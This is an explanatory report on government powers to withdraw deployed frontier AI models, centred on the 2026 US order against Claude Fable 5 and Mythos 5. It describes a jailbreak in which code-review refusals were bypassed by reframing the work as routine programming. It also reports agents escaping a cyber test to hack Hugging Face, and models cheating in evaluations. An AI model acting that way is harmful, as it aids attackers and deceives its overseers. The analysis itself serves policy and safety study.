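# How governments can halt or restrict a deployed frontier AI model after a dangerous capability is found

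## What it means for a government to withdraw one AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers sell access to these models to businesses and the public, and some of the models' abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can help attackers as well as defenders. Sometimes a dangerous ability, or a failure of the measures meant to contain it, is discovered only after a model is on sale. A government may then want to withdraw that model, close it to certain users or bar its export, while leaving competing models on the market. The United States issued an order of this kind on 12 June 2026, covering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted it on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described the order as the country's first of this kind.

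### Weights, hosted access and open release

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways developers release models on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, only the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. Under all these forms of hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. At the open end, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, sometimes along with the training code and data.

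The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it within hours by refusing to answer requests. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Such a shutdown is easy to reverse because the weights remain intact. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised that users would regain access the day after the order ended. But the provider can't take back answers the model has already given, including those a rival has collected in bulk to train its own model. Anthropic tried to block this practice, called distillation, when it launched Fable 5.

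Publishing a model's weights ends the provider's control over it. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo the release.

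Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by withdrawing a hosted one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If this pattern holds, withdrawing a hosted model would keep its cyber capabilities from determined attackers for well under a year. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

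### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers combine several because each sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The company trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems, check the output as the model generates it, and in higher-risk cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation. Flagged activity can lead to a review of the user's account, which may reveal a pattern of abuse that no single conversation shows. Fable 5 adds a softer alternative to refusal. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer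 than 5% of sessions.

A developer that wants its classifiers to miss fewer harmful requests has to let them block more harmless ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To save computing power, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes running more demanding checks only on content that a lighter check has already flagged.

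A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. In Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak only gets a user into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and other evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues cite a public exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they describe a cycle in which developers train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones. The fact that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore weak evidence of danger. The danger depends largely on how broad the jailbreak is and on the capability gain, meaning what the model lets a user do beyond what other available tools allow.

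The same skill often serves both attack and defence, so a safeguard that stops a criminal from searching for software flaws also stops an engineer who wants to repair them. Developers have responded by selling the same model in two versions. Anthropic made Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI similarly offered versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards to organisations that the US government had approved.

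This practice relies heavily on the safeguards, since they are all that separates the public version from the restricted one. The Center for AI Safety argues that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public version, it could pose a risk serious enough to justify intervention, because Anthropic itself had judged the less guarded version too risky for general release. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that the method reported to the government exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos 5. The two positions are compatible because the Center's argument depends on the safeguards failing easily and widely, which testing would have to establish.

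### How a dangerous capability comes to light

A capability discovery is a finding, made before or after release, that a model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards fail to prevent it. Testing before release catches only some of these problems. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to AI incidents, explains that testing methods are immature, that some dangers arise only when a model interacts with real users and other systems, and that people keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

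The developer's own tests remain the most common starting point for public claims about a model's dangers. The developer learns of a danger first, and the government learns what the developer chooses or has agreed to pass on. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It limited the model to selected defenders from the start, so no withdrawal was needed. Developers also look for ways around their models' safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to report flaws in Fable 5 through a bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The drawback of relying on developers is that a company that finds a danger in its own model also stands to lose sales.

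Government testers can learn of a problem before the developer does, although they usually work with its cooperation. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in brief testing, and Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model. Timing matters most for open weights, because they can't be withheld once they are published. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the most recent leading models.

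Outside researchers and business partners decide whom to tell about what they find. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, took its report on Fable 5 to administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat when it called the company on 12 June. Without such details, a developer has to account for a finding it cannot yet reproduce. Anthropic has since opened a channel for researchers to send it suspected jailbreaks directly.

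The victim of an attack by an AI model may be the first to notice it, without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and reached the internet. About 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but could not identify its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A government relying only on incident reports would have learned of the attack well before it learned which model to act against.

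### From a request to permanent withdrawal

Government action ranges from a telephone call to the end of a product. The main forms, from mildest to strongest, are these:

| Action | What the government does | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks the developer to hold back or limit the model, with no legal duty to comply | Whoever the developer allows |
| Staged release | Secures access for a few approved users before the public, by request or by order | The approved users, then everyone |
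| Limits on certain users | Bars a group, for example by country or nationality | Everyone outside the group |
| Licence requirement | Forbids supply to a class of users without official permission | Users outside the class, and those with a licence |
| Suspension | Orders the developer to stop access until further notice | Nobody, for the time being |
| Permanent withdrawal | Orders the developer to end access for good, and perhaps to destroy the weights | Nobody |

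The milder forms of withdrawal are often combined. In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including cyber-defenders. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

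A legal restriction can have a broader effect in practice than its terms require. The order of 12 June barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so the order led to a suspension for all of them. A licence requirement can likewise amount to a ban if the licensing agency grants no licences.

A government can also ask a developer to restrict a model without shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* lists caps on the number of requests, an end to fine-tuning, limits on the model's use of other software, and bans on particular uses. It also suggests approving certain customers in advance, such as emergency services, to retain access when others lose it. *Deployment Corrections* favours such targeted steps because a full shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. The disruption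 grows the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. Fable 5 was also three days old when the order arrived.

### Action against one model and rules for all models

An order against one model is based on evidence about that model and binds one company, whereas a general rule binds every developer in advance, usually after public consultation. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires every high-risk AI system to have a stop button or something similar. General rules give more warning and treat competitors alike, but they take longer to make, and few yet deal with stopping a system. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties to stop in only seven. None fully specified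 how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

Orders against individual models can become an unwritten rule. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that each enforcement decision sets a precedent and that together the precedents begin to work like a regulation, but without the usual notice and comment. There were signs of this within a day of the June order. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

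The scope of such a regime depends on a choice that Hoefer thinks the government has so far made only implicitly. The government could restrict a model only when the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Restrictions would then be rare and would not burden domestic companies over abilities available everywhere. Alternatively, the government could restrict any model that has a sensitive capability. This would catch far more models, but there is a serious case for it, because a capability that has spread cannot be taken back and proof that it is new may arrive too late. Hoefer also points out that the broader test is easier to administer, because officials would not need to know what every other model in the world can do. CAISI already tests models, but the United States has not published a standard that links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

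### The steps of an intervention

Under pressure a government may compress or skip some of the steps. Only about a day separated Amazon's call to officials from the binding letter to Anthropic. In order, they are:

1. Check the finding: reproduce it, establish how broad it is, and compare the model with others already available.
2. Ask the developer to fix the problem, or to limit or pause the model while it does so.
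3. If the developer refuses or cannot act in time, choose a legal power that reaches the model and the people who use it.
4. Set the scope, including which versions and users the order covers and whether defenders or essential services keep their access.
5. Carry out the order and confirm that access has ended wherever the provider offers the model.
6. Give the developer notice and reasons, warn customers who depend on the model, and provide a way to challenge the decision.
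7. Review the order as the developer changes its safeguards and testers examine them again.
8. Lift the order, in stages if the evidence supports reopening to some users sooner. In June 2026 the government let a set of US organisations back into Mythos 5 four days before it removed the controls altogether.
9. Protect the flow of information, so that developers and researchers who find the next dangerous capability still have reason to report it.

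## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

### From Mythos Preview to the launch of Fable 5

In the two months before the order, Anthropic steadily widened access to its strongest models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology and financial firms through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. After consulting US security agencies, it added about 40 American software companies. Foreign governments and businesses then asked for access. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

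One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off the company's access, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did so. SK Telecom, which some news outlets named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China. White House officials gave Axios a similar account for *They screwed us* (2026), but added that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials therefore had export controls in mind before anyone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5.

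Relations between Anthropic and the government were also poor because of a dispute over military use. On 3 March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, and officials had until August to set out how they would decide which models it covered. Anthropic had nonetheless worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A source close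 to the company told Axios that Anthropic notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object. People close to the matter went further, telling the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch (republished in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). Since no formal approval process yet existed, the two accounts may refer to the same conversations.

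Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June, limiting Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### Amazon's report

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. In their tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, told Anthropic about the findings first.

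The government learned of the finding on Thursday 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

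### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials to decide on a response. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

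Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

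Amodei joined three calls that day with about half a dozen senior officials, among them Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials urged him to withdraw the model and work with the government on the weakness. Cai and Haslett, citing administration sources, report that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

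If the Anthropic source has the times right, the 90-minute deadline expired at about 2:30 pm. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company almost three hours later, at 5:21 pm. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's, treat the 90 minutes as Anthropic's time to comply with the letter. But according to the hour-by-hour reporting, the deadline came from the earlier telephone call, and Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately.

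Lutnick and Amodei spoke again that evening. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point". The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the call. The letter restricted only foreign users, so under its terms Anthropic's American customers could have kept using the models. If the report is accurate, Lutnick intended the restriction to shut down the models for everyone.

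By about 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### What the letter demanded

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls on civilian technology, can send such a letter privately, with no public rulemaking. Bloomberg made the letter's full wording public on 16 June.

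Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the words quoted by Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered four kinds of transfer:

- exports from the United States;
- re-exports from one foreign country to another;
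- transfers within a single country;
- deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States and the law treats this as an export to that person's country.

News reports generally described the people affected as foreign nationals, but the legal term, "foreign person", is slightly narrower. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation not incorporated there. The restriction still applied to many people working in the country, including some of Anthropic's staff.

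Lutnick set out how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic also complained that his letter lacked specific details of the national security concern.

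The letter relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Lawyers dispute whether the power covers a model that customers can only use remotely.

### The administration's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI and crypto czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claims that a highly credible partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that it reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox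 Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic gave its own account in a public statement on the night of the order, and people close to the company later added to it.

| Point at issue | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | A trusted partner showed the guardrails failing, and the failure was serious | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak; the demonstration Anthropic saw found minor flaws that were already known |
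| The request | Fix the problem or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| The chance to cooperate | Officials spent hours "begging" the company to work with them | Officials never asked the company to work with them |
| The response | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the concerns | The company never refused to fix anything, and it lacked details of the threat |
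| The order | A last resort | A disproportionate response to what was probably a misunderstanding |

Some of these claims can be reconciled. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could fairly describe Amodei's request for more time as a refusal, and Anthropic could truthfully say that it had never refused to repair a flaw. Contact began at about 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline, but it continued for hours, until the letter arrived. The accounts do conflict over whether officials offered to work with the company on a repair, and both versions come from people who spoke anonymously.

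Anthropic's complaint about missing details concerned what the government had told it. The company already had Amazon's findings, and by the night of 12 June it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It therefore knew a good deal about the probable jailbreak, but it had to infer that this was the government's concern and could not tell whether officials had other evidence.

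Anthropic's larger objection was to the standard the government had applied. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would halt every new release by every leading developer. The company said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The administration answered that Anthropic itself had warned of the danger. Cai and Haslett report that White House officials had heard Amodei compare the risks of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he was unwilling to take the model down over a known weakness.

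In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the government had acted merely on Amazon's word. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this work was done elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still fail in a particular case, so Anthropic's account does not refute Kessler, but it leaves unclear what the evaluation behind the order found.

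### What remains disputed

News reports conflict about what Jassy told officials and when. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he spoke to Bessent on Thursday and described the jailbreak, but stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by GeekWire, reported that Jassy told Bessent Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful in cyberattacks. The Financial Times reported his broader concern about frontier models and placed the discussion on Friday. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5's vulnerabilities, and another person told WIRED that Jassy had tried to reach Amodei first.

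Jassy may have made both points, perhaps on both days. The difference matters because a warning about every frontier model would not by itself explain an order against one company. Amazon declined to share details of its discussions, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny to Congress that Jassy had raised concerns.

It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. A person familiar with the company's discussions told Cai and Haslett that it was responding to a government request for feedback, while WIRED's reporter heard that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. If the government did ask for the test, official scrutiny was partly responsible for the discovery.

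*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge traced the concern to the earlier incident involving a Glasswing partner. That explanation is plausible, since officials had threatened export controls over a foreign partner only weeks before, but the government has not published evidence either way.

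Critics also suspected political retaliation. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by writing on X that events had proved him right to expel Anthropic from his department.

### Two weeks of negotiation

Officials initially gave different descriptions of what would end the order. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told the Financial Times that repairing the jailbreak could be enough. In other press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which security experts regard as impossible with current methods. Anthropic could repair the jailbreak itself, but it had no control over the government's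 security systems and no known way to make guardrails impossible to bypass.

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. POLITICO's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) describes these as the first in-person talks since the shutdown. Technical staff, including Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, led the meetings, and Anthropic explained how its safeguards worked. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, but by Thursday 18 June they were reportedly working on a deal that would include a shared method for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

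Anthropic also changed its negotiators. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that this helped reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks. Meanwhile, outside pressure grew. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, and an Anthropic customer sued.

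### The return of the models

The government reopened access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, so access was only partly restored even for defenders.

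Lutnick wrote that talks had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for these trusted partners. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 returned first, although it was less guarded, because the government could name everyone who would use it.

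On the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to foreign persons in the United States.

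Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services and was due to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, although the legal change did not require this. Anthropic had restored it to the approved US organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

### The new classifier and its cost

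The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so it is hard to compare with the rate the company reported at launch. It promised to reduce these false alarms over the following weeks. Anthropic judged that the behaviour in Amazon's report was routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and found in tests that weaker models could do the same. On that view, it made Fable 5 less useful to close a gap that it considered harmless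 but that the administration had wanted closed from the start.

It is less clear how the change addressed the legal reason for the order, the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. Anthropic did not announce a new way to check users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted at the time that it was still unclear what the company had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns about foreign access.

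### What Anthropic promised

The letter of 30 June records three commitments, as Spencer Fane summarises it: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for releasing its present and later models, and tell them about malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer set of promises to the government the same day:

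1. **Access before release.** When a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. **Fast sharing of information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards so that others can test them. It will give the government its threat intelligence reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order established.
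3. **Resources for joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, set aside significant computing power for government testing and research, and contribute its expertise in attacking and evaluating models.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and will supply tests and tools that the government can apply to the whole industry.

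Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

Anthropic's commitments to the government are backed by a threat of enforcement, although its announcement presents them as collaboration. In the final paragraph of the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the Commerce Department's right to reconsider a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of those commitments have not been disclosed and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls. Customers who rely on Fable 5 therefore cannot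 judge how close Anthropic might be to a breach.

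## Checking the discovery before acting

Before restricting a model, an official needs to know whether other testers can reproduce the finding, what it lets an attacker do, how far that exceeds what other tools allow, and how fast the danger could spread. In June 2026, officials had no agreed method for answering these questions. Mowshowitz pointed out that the benchmarking process called for in the 2 June executive order did not yet exist, and Anthropic wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak.

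### What an official has to establish

Someone other than the discoverer should repeat the finding on the version of the model that customers use. The tester should record failed attempts as well as successes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI also found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a brief test may miss an ability that a patient, well-funded attacker would find.

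The tester then has to work out how much of an attack the model performs. After finding a flaw, the attacker in a typical intrusion must still write code to exploit it, gain wider privileges and move from one machine to the next. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's classifiers reflect this. Anthropic intends to block exploit development and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It treats finding easier flaws as low-risk, although the safety margin still blocks many such requests, and it considers repairing simple flaws harmless.

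How much a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argued that the June order achieved little because at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States. He added that China had announced programs that find flaws about as well as Mythos does. His argument is strongest against Lutnick's stated reason for the order, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. It applies less to criminals, who lack a state's tools.

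Many criminals, however, can already carry out attacks with cheaper models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Withdrawing one frontier model would do little to stop attacks that use open models. But the NCSC also found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so a tester who looks only for new abilities will underestimate some dangers.

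A fair comparison uses other models with their safeguards on, as an attacker would find them. AISI had found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so Anthropic was not the only company with a model that capable when it launched Fable 5. But OpenAI's safeguards limit what an attacker can get from GPT-5.5.

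A short jailbreak prompt can spread within hours once someone posts it. The underlying ability spreads more slowly, as other developers catch up. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, which suggests roughly how long that takes. An official who expects a technique to become public tomorrow has reason to act on weaker evidence than one whose source has kept it confidential.

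### The comparison in the Fable case

Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report using other models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration. These were the same three models, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

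Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary programming task. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

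An attacker could misuse this process because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it (Fortune, 2026). They could submit another organisation's code, see what the model changed, and learn where the weakness was. Moussouris nonetheless told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the report. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly wrong, because Anthropic's later classifier blocks the technique almost every time. However, it also flags more harmless coding requests, as she had predicted.

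Her reading supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. Mowshowitz called her the only outside expert known to have had access to it, and had seen nobody claim she was mistaken.

The exploit demonstration is the hardest part of the report for Anthropic to dismiss, because the company's published rules list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work inside its safety margin. The demonstration may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since a script often has to trigger a flaw to check that a repair works. If so, it was both a defensive tool and a small breach of Anthropic's rules.

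Anthropic gave no figures or methods for CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards. That view is evidence that Fable 5 was generally hard to misuse, but it does not show how much harm this particular technique could have done.

### When the demonstration is harmless but the safeguard has failed

Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may be less than the technique could yield. The best reply to Anthropic came from Mowshowitz, a critic of the order, who compared the situation to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers. The damage is minor, but the bear is loose. A user who can get past Fable 5's safeguards to find an easy flaw might also get past them to find a serious one. The reply is strong because only those safeguards separate Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5.

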